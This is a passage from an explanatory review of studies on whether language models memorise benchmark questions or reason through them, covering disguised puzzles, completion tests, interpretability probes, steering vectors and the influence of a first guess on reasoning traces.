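The letter swaps have to preserve the grammatical patterns. In Turkish, the ending that means "without" is -siz, -suz, -süz or -sız, depending on the last vowel before it. For example, it is -siz after *e* or *i* and -suz after *o* or *u*. A swap that separated *e* from *i* would hide the pattern the solver needs to find. The researchers therefore kept such pairs together and wrote separate rules for each problem.

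The best models scored about 0.59 on the originals and at most 0.48 on the disguised versions. Some of this loss may come from the strange spelling. To measure that effect, Khouja and colleagues gave 172 people a problem chosen at random from six fairly easy ones, in either its original or its disguised form. People scored 5.7 points lower on the disguised problems. On the same six, the models lost 8.6 points on average, but reasoning models lost only 5.8. Memorisation therefore explains practically none of the reasoning models' loss on these easier problems.

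A model can also do better on an original problem than on its disguised version because it knows the language, even if it has never seen the problem. When the researchers removed the examples needed to solve the problems, GPT-4o still got 8% of the original questions right but only 2% of the disguised ones, because it could already translate some of the sentences, for example into Welsh. Scores also fell by about as much on five competition problems from 2025 that nobody had yet published online. Disguise therefore keeps a model from using general knowledge as well as memorised answers, and the drop in score combines both effects.

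### Older and newer questions

Unpublished problems are useful because a model can't have trained on them. Published questions can serve a similar purpose if some appeared before the model's training cutoff and others after it. A model that relies on memorised questions should do worse on the newer ones.

Jo and colleagues tested GPT-4o on 1,191 questions from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises, and it solved 63% of them. Among questions the site rates medium or hard, it did worse on those added more recently. They conclude that its ability comes from memorisation rather than reasoning, but the results don't support such a strong claim.

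Newer questions may simply be harder, even within the same difficulty rating, because a site that already has the standard exercises needs less obvious ones. The researchers could have matched old and new questions more closely in difficulty by using LeetCode's record of how many submitted solutions are correct. They also ordered the questions by number without comparing them with the date GPT-4o's training data ends. A sudden drop in performance at that date would suggest memorisation, while a gradual decline could have many causes.

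Even a sudden drop in accuracy on newer questions would not show that the model had stored complete answers to the older ones, because older questions also have more discussions and similar exercises around them. A new question may also be a reworded old one, which a model could solve from memory. The comparison is most convincing when a separate test shows that the model can recite the old questions but not the new ones.

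### Finishing a half-shown question

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, tested for verbatim memorisation by showing models only the start of problems from several mathematics tests. One problem in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500, starts with "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". From this, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, correctly completed the question with "2²⁴ a perfect *n*th power?" and then gave the right answer, 7. Llama 3.1 8B produced a different question from the same opening.

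The table shows the percentage of problems for which each model produced the exact remaining text. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a version of Qwen specialised for mathematics. AIME is the American school competition that Golikov and colleagues used in scrambled form, and LiveMathBench is a test from May 2025.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, first 80% shown | First 60% shown | First 40% shown | Llama 3.1 8B, first 60% shown |
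|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 65.8 | 54.6 | 39.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 56.7 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 0.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 16.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| LiveMathBench | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Given the first 60% of each problem's text, Qwen completed over half of the MATH-500 problems but none of the problems in the two newest tests. Comparing old tests with new ones, and Qwen with Llama, rules out the explanation that the endings were easy to guess. Some endings are easy to guess when more of the text is shown, since even Llama completed 10% of the AIME 2025 problems from the first 80%. This test therefore needs a long enough missing part, and a comparison model or newer questions to show how often guessing succeeds.

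Wu and colleagues also tested whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B could answer MATH-500 problems correctly when shown only the first 60% of each. It answered 53.6% correctly, almost the same as the share of problems whose missing text it could complete, but only 2% on LiveMathBench. Qwen may have memorised the answers, but it could also have recited the missing part of each question and then solved the problem. Its output for the problem about 2²⁴ does include a full calculation. Reciting a question proves that the model has seen it, but only a separate test can show whether the model needs that memory to answer.

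Reinforcement learning rewards some of a model's answers so that it gives more like them. When other researchers trained Qwen this way, its MATH-500 score rose even when the rewards were random. Wu and colleagues reproduced this effect, then repeated the experiment with newly generated arithmetic problems, where only rewards for correct answers led to steady improvement. They conclude that the random rewards had mainly helped Qwen retrieve what it had memorised.

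A model may also fail to recite a question it has seen, because it remembers the content in other words or because later training taught it not to reproduce long texts. A failed completion is therefore much weaker evidence that the model has not seen the question than a successful one is that it has.

### Completing text that was removed

Even a perfect completion does not prove that a particular text was in the training data. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested this by training models from scratch on a known collection of web text. They found about 150,000 passages, each 50 tokens long, whose second half a model with 1.6 billion parameters could reproduce exactly when given the first half. They then deleted these passages from the training data and trained a new model on the rest.

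The new models could still complete up to 40% of the deleted passages. In every case the researchers looked up, the training data still contained a near-copy that the filter had missed. With a stricter filter, which deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with a passage, the models could complete about 1%. More of the passages they could still complete were then predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals.

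The difference between a text and its near-copy matters less for judging a test score than for a copyright dispute, where it may be crucial, because a near-copy of a question can supply the answer just as well. Predictable patterns are a more serious problem for ordering and counting tasks, because a model can continue such a pattern by generalising, and the completion test can then wrongly count the result as memorisation.

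The study also shows a way to hide contamination. The researchers took recent texts and created up to 2,000 garbled copies of each, for instance by replacing every second token with a random one. No copy contained a stretch of the original long enough for a standard search to find. After brief training on these copies, even a model with half a billion parameters could reproduce a text word for word. A dishonest developer could do this with test questions and then truthfully report that a search of the training data had found none of them.

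### Tracing a wrong count

Researchers with access to a model's training data can look for the source of a particular mistake. In *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning One Token at a Time*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this for OLMo 2 13B, an open model with a public, searchable training corpus. In one task, the model had to count, step by step, how often one fruit appeared in a list of 10 to 50 items containing only two kinds of fruit.

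The model was right 43.1% of the time with common fruit names, and 19.2% of the time on a harder set with rarer names and longer lists. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rare words, since longer lists are harder to count whatever is in them.

To examine a single token in the model's working, Li and colleagues take the 20 tokens that the model considered most likely at that point. They rank them by the probability the model gave them and by how often each one follows the same preceding words in the training data. The score is the rank correlation between the two:

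$$\text{local score} = \rho\big(\text{probability of each token},\ \text{frequency after the preceding words}\big)$$

A score near 1 means the model's preferences closely follow the phrases in its training text. Two further scores are based on how often each candidate token occurs together with words from the question and from earlier in the model's answer. The researchers attribute the token to whichever source has the highest score.

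In one example, the model listed pitangas and yumberries one by one and then wrongly wrote that "pitanga" was "appearing 5 times". The local score for "5" was 0.81, compared with 0.24 for the earlier answer and 0.03 for the question. The researchers conclude that the common phrase "appearing 5" influenced the model more than the actual count did. The error may also have another cause. The list printed in the paper has nine items but the model numbered ten, so its count seems to have gone wrong before it reached the total.

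In the fruit-counting task, the local source had the highest score for 52% of wrong tokens on the easier lists and 66% on the harder ones. These shares are limited evidence of memorisation because one of the three sources always has the highest score, even if all the scores are low. Language models also learn to follow the frequencies in their training text, so some correlation with those frequencies is normal for correct tokens too. On the common versions of the tasks, correct steps had higher memorisation scores than incorrect ones.

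A stricter test is whether the scores can identify the mistake. In the fruit-counting task, the token with the highest score was wrong in 21% of cases, compared with 10% for a token chosen at random. The method therefore does better than chance but misses most errors. It also depends on other models to identify the wrong step and the wrong token. It requires access to the training data, which most developers keep private, so nobody outside those companies can use it on the leading models.

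### Right once, or right every time

When a model's training data isn't public, repeating questions and asking variants of them is still the most practical test. The best current models do well on easy questions, but they aren't completely consistent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find simple, arranged in groups of four closely related versions.

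The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right four times within a group to get credit, these five averaged 85.8%, with scores from 80.5% to 92.4%. Across all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

That loss of consistency might look like memorisation, as though the models knew one version of each question and not the others. But a model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random would be right four times in a row with a probability of

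$$0.97^4 \approx 0.885$$

The best models' average is only slightly lower than this, so occasional slips could explain most of the drop. Taking the worst of several results lowers the score of any solver that sometimes makes mistakes, so the same caution applies to *LingOly-TOO*, where GPT-5's score falls from 0.48 to 0.29 if only the worst version of each problem counts.

The kinds of mistakes also suggest that the models weren't relying on recall. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in Kelly and colleagues' test, and extra reasoning helped far less with images than with text. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many at the front have no steam rising from them. A model that overlooks a wisp of steam can miscount one picture and count the next correctly without having memorised either.

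## Does step-by-step reasoning override a recalled answer?

Step-by-step reasoning often overrides a recalled answer, but not reliably. It works best when a model can answer the question by writing out short steps, as in counting letters. It helps much less with altered puzzles, where a model may misread the question as the original and solve that instead.

### Two routes to the same answer

One explanation for this pattern is that pretraining strengthens anything inside a model that helps predict the next word. When the training text contains a famous riddle followed by its solution, a memorised shortcut from the phrasing to the solution and a general ability to work out the answer both help, so training strengthens both. The model can keep the shortcut even when it no longer needs it, and later training in written reasoning may not remove it.

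The layers of a language model add their results to a running total, so two routes can influence the same answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a shortcut adds 3 to the score of "two" and a general method adds 2 to the score of "three". If these are the only candidates, the probability of "three" is

$$P(\text{three}) = \frac{e^{2}}{e^{2} + e^{3}} \approx 0.27$$

If written steps raise the general method's contribution from 2 to 5, the probability rises to 0.88. On the original question, the general method and the shortcut favour the same answer, so the shortcut does no harm.

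If this explanation is right, the correct answer should sometimes be detectable inside a model that gives a wrong one. Weakening the shortcut should restore the correct answer, as when Transluce suppressed neurons linked to dates and Bible verses and Llama stopped choosing 9.11 as the larger number. Written reasoning should help, but the shortcut should still have some influence.

The shortcut also shouldn't determine the answer every time. Fascendini and colleagues found that models looked for a trick in 82.7% of their answers to original riddles but 49.7% of answers to altered ones, so the edits often changed how the models approached the question.

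### Letter counts that the last layers outweigh

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* tests the first prediction on twelve open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. The models had to say immediately how many times a letter occurs in a word, and most did little better than guessing. The researchers trained simple classifiers to read the correct count from the models' internal activity, then tested the classifiers on new words.

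In Qwen 2.5 3B, the classifiers were more than 90% accurate on single tokens in the early layers and more than 80% accurate at the end of the word. Accuracy fell below 80% at the end of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. The classifiers could recover the count even when the model's answer was wrong.

The researchers also converted the activity at each layer into a provisional answer, as if that layer were the last. When Qwen answered wrongly, its final layer raised the probability of its default answer, "1", by about 30%. In Llama 3.2 3B, which spread its answers almost evenly over the possible counts, the final layer raised the probability of the wrong answer by about 7%. Larger versions of the models and versions trained to follow instructions showed similar patterns.

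The paper concludes that models frequently compute the right count and then suppress it. The evidence better supports the weaker claim that models have the information they need and don't use it. A classifier may read the spelling from the model's activity and do the adding itself. The analysis of the last layers covers only wrong answers, where the wrong number must end up ahead of the right one. A stricter test would disable the suppressing parts of those layers and check whether accuracy rises.

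### Memorised answers that use the general method

In *Reason to Rote*, Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) deliberately made a small model memorise answers. They trained it from scratch on 40,000 additions of four-digit numbers, 5% of which had wrong answers. For example, 3012 + 2473 is 5485, but the training text might give 7143. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit in that position, so correct addition could not produce any part of it.

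The model learned to add before it memorised the false answers in its training data. After about 4,000 training steps, it gave the true sum for nearly all the problems whose training answers were false. By the end of training, it gave the false answers to nearly all of those problems, while still adding new numbers correctly.

The true sums remained detectable inside the model. In the second-to-last layer, the model's activity indicated the true first digit in about 50% of the memorised problems and the false one in about 10%. In the final layer, these shares were about 0% and 100%.

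A second model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" The general method is to find Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush, Helen. A model that has memorised a false answer to the whole question could give that answer without identifying Drew. But when the researchers removed information about the mentor from the model's internal activity, memorised answers became substantially less probable, though the drop was smaller than for correct answers to new questions.

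The two routes are therefore less separate than in the simple explanation. In these models, memorisation worked by changing the general method's results late in the process. When Du and colleagues replaced activity in the addition model with activity from an earlier version that had not yet memorised anything, the false answers largely disappeared and answers to new sums stayed correct.

These models had only four or eight layers, and their memorised answers contradicted the general rule. But the usual answer to a famous riddle is correct, and a large model may learn that answer before it can work it out. Du and colleagues point out that memorisation comes first in some other experiments.

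### Removing recitation from a model

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, edited a trained model, OLMo 2 7B, to weaken its memory. They used the curvature of the training penalty, which describes how sharply the penalty rises as someone moves the model's internal numbers away from their trained values in a particular direction. A memorised passage is fragile, so some directions have high curvature for it. But those directions differ from passage to passage, which matters when the curvature $c_i$ is averaged over *N* texts:

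$$\bar{c} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i$$

Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single memorised passage and 0 for 999 other texts, for an average of 0.1. A direction that a general method uses might have a curvature of 5 for every text, and so average 5. Removing the directions with the lowest averages should therefore erase many memorised passages and spare the general methods.

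The researchers did this in three of the model's layers. Exact recitation of memorised training passages fell from 99.9% to 3.4%, while other abilities suffered to different degrees:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering factual questions from a supplied text | 93–99% |
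| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

The clearest support for the second prediction came from an image-recognition model trained with random labels on 10% of its pictures. It could learn those labels only by memorising them. Before the edit, it gave the memorised label for 81.6% of these pictures and the true label for 10.5%. After the edit, it gave the memorised label for 3.5% and the true label for 66.5%. The model evidently had a general way of recognising most of these pictures, which the memorised labels had hidden.

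The loss in mathematics is harder to interpret. In one problem about sheep, the edited language model wrote the same correct steps as before the edit but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. The model may have memorised small sums, or arithmetic may depend on precise mechanisms that it uses for little else. Merullo and colleagues leave both possibilities open.

The edit also damaged rare facts far more than common ones, so it might not remove the answer to a very famous riddle. That is the kind of recalled answer that leads to mistakes when someone changes the wording.

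### Shifting a model between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, changed a model's activity while it answered, without editing the model itself. They averaged the activity *h* over questions that call for reasoning and over questions that call for recall, and took the difference:

$$r = \bar{h}_{\text{reasoning}} - \bar{h}_{\text{recall}}, \qquad h' = h + \alpha r$$

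A positive α shifts the activity towards the reasoning average, and a negative α towards the recall average. The researchers tuned α for each of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Llama 3 8B, shifting towards reasoning raised accuracy from 24.2% to 33.5% on exam questions that need reasoning, and from 49.0% to 53.1% on GSM8K's school maths problems. Shifting towards recall raised accuracy from 41.1% to 48.3% on exam questions that need memory.

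Shifting the models towards recall lowered their GSM8K scores less than their scores on Apple's reworked versions of the same problems. A very small shift raised the GSM8K scores slightly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the models were partly remembering GSM8K. That is plausible, but the reworked problems also contain larger numbers, so anything that weakens calculation would lower scores on them more.

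The direction may also reflect what a question is about, such as sums or facts, rather than how the model answers it. GPT-4o sorted the exam questions by how much reasoning they seemed to need, but this sorting doesn't show how the tested models reached their answers. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) accepts that a single direction can separate the two kinds of question, but notes that studying one version of a model cannot show whether the direction stays the same after further training.

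The largest language model in any of these internal studies has 9 billion parameters. The leading models are presumably much larger, and their shortcuts could be weaker or stronger. Two of the studies also looked only at answers given without written working.

### A first guess that keeps coming back

Dang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The First Impression Problem*, measured how a quick guess affects the reasoning that follows it. They asked reasoning models in Chinese how often a letter occurs in a word. For each question, they made the model answer 64 times without reasoning, then let it reason normally. They split the questions in half by how far the guesses were from the model's final answer.

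| Model | Right at once | Right after reasoning | Tokens used, guesses near the final answer | Tokens used, guesses far from it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 55.8% | 99.2% | 557 | 736 |
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 92.6% | 716 | 866 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 17.3% | 73.3% | 944 | 1,229 |

Written reasoning corrected nearly all of R1's wrong guesses and most of the other models'. But when the guesses were far from the final answer, the models wrote 21% to 32% more. In the cases that Dang and colleagues broke down further, the models reached a first answer after about the same number of tokens whatever their guesses had been, and wrote the extra text afterwards, while rechecking. This suggests that the extra length was not simply due to hard words, which might cause both bad guesses and long reasoning.

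The researchers then planted a wrong guess in the 14-billion-parameter model by training it on 50 rewordings of a false statement about the letters in one word. When asked about that word, the model wrote 455 tokens on average and was right 83.4% of the time, compared with 355 tokens and 89.5% after training on false statements about other words. For words the model had guessed badly, training on true statements shortened its reasoning from 601 tokens to 412 and raised its accuracy from 67.0% to 76.6%. What the model remembered therefore affected its final answers even when it reasoned in writing.

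In another experiment, Dang and colleagues deleted the question as soon as the model had written a first answer. This cut the text it wrote after that point by 31% to 54% across five sets of problems, and accuracy mostly stayed the same or rose. They suggest that looking back at the question brings back the first guess. The model may also recheck less because it no longer has a question to check against.

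DeepSeek-R1's reasoning about the number of r's in "strawberry" shows a conflict between counting and recall. R1 spells the word, counts three r's, and then writes "I remember strawberry having two Rs". It recounts several times before answering three. In 2024, chatbots became well known for wrongly answering two, so R1 may have learned that answer from text about their mistake.

*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) describes a small reasoning model from Microsoft and includes a similar example. Asked about "strawberrry", with an extra r, the model finds r's at positions 3, 8, 9 and 10 and counts four. It then raises the possibility that the user meant the ordinary word, spells that word with three r's, and writes in the same sentence that the word "has two R's". After more recounting, it gives the right answer, four.

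The false statement could be a recalled answer that the model repeated despite counting correctly. But the model also keeps confusing the total number of r's with the number after the e, and the ordinary word does have two r's after the e, so the trace doesn't establish where the false statement came from.

### Reasoning in "answer only" replies

To measure how much written reasoning helps, researchers need to know how well a model does without it, but models often write out reasoning even when asked for the answer alone. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) told 29 open models to give only the final answer. On average, the models still wrote more than 16 tokens for 43% of the questions on both GSM8K and MATH-500. About two thirds of these long replies contained a reasoning step, compared with at most 1% of the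 short ones. Even when the instruction banned working "under any circumstances", a third of the replies were long.

For comparison, the researchers forced an immediate answer by writing the start of the reply for the model and cutting it off after at most 16 more tokens. If long replies are about as accurate as full reasoning and short ones about as accurate as forced answers, then

$$\text{gain over requested answers} \approx (1 - w) \times \text{gain over forced answers}$$

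where *w* is the share of long replies. Qwen4-Max, a leading commercial model, gave long replies to 79% of the MATH-500 questions with its reasoning mode switched off. Telling it to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over its forced answers. The formula predicts a gain of about 3.4 points over its requested answers, and the measured gain was 2.7. Someone who saw only the second figure would conclude that reasoning barely helps this model.

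The size of this distortion varies between models, so it also affects comparisons between them. In about one in five pairs of models, forcing direct answers instead of just requesting them reversed which model gained more from reasoning. Ariel and colleagues checked 20 published comparisons and found that only four had prevented the models from reasoning in their direct answers.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet did about equally badly on the altered problems of RoR-Bench with its reasoning mode on or off. But it could still write out steps with the mode off, which weakens the result as evidence that reasoning does nothing to override a recalled answer. Dai and Fan's finding that reasoning didn't help models count further is less affected, because reasoning lengthened their models' output so much that most answers without it must have been short.

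Dang and colleagues got immediate answers by ending the model's reasoning and beginning the answer themselves, so these were close to forced answers. Forcing has its own drawback, because beginning a model's reply for it can change how it answers.

### When the working repeats the recalled answer

Models count letters well when they write out their reasoning, and GPT-4o did so almost perfectly. Once a model has spelled the word out, both the written list and a recalled total such as "two" can influence its answer.

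When a puzzle has been altered, a model can recall the original before its first step of reasoning. When o1 was asked about a boat drifting downstream, it solved the problem for a boat under power. Its arithmetic was correct, so checking the calculation would not have exposed the mistake. Malek and colleagues found that reasoning models gave the original puzzle's solution to about a fifth of the versions that had been made trivial.

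Models show a similar weakness on probability puzzles. In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026), models solved nearly all the classic problems, but their scores fell by more than 20% on average when the same problems were disguised. Models that did not reason in writing did worst, although they differed from the rest in many other ways. In the Monty Hall problem, a game-show puzzle, the contestant should switch doors. The test included a changed version in which the contestant should stay, but several models still recommended switching.

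A recalled answer can also appear at the end of step-by-step reasoning. *ReverseMath* (2026) reverses known problems so that the quantity to find is different, and reports that models sometimes give the original answer anyway. In one case, a model correctly reached −1, then wrote that a number of feet cannot be negative and that 100 − |−1| = 20. That expression equals 99, and 20 was the answer to the original problem. A negative length is a fair reason to doubt the result, but it doesn't explain why the model gave 20. Models repeated original answers more often on older tests, as expected if they were recalling them.

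A model also generates its reasoning steps by predicting the next word, so common phrases can influence them, as in the miscounted list of fruit that Li and colleagues examined. Even with reasoning, o1 was still biased towards probable text, decoding likely sentences more accurately than unlikely ones.

Step-by-step reasoning should be more likely to override a recalled answer if the model first states what the question asks and under which conditions. Jo's small car-wash experiment gives some support for this, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better when it had to state the situation and the task before answering.
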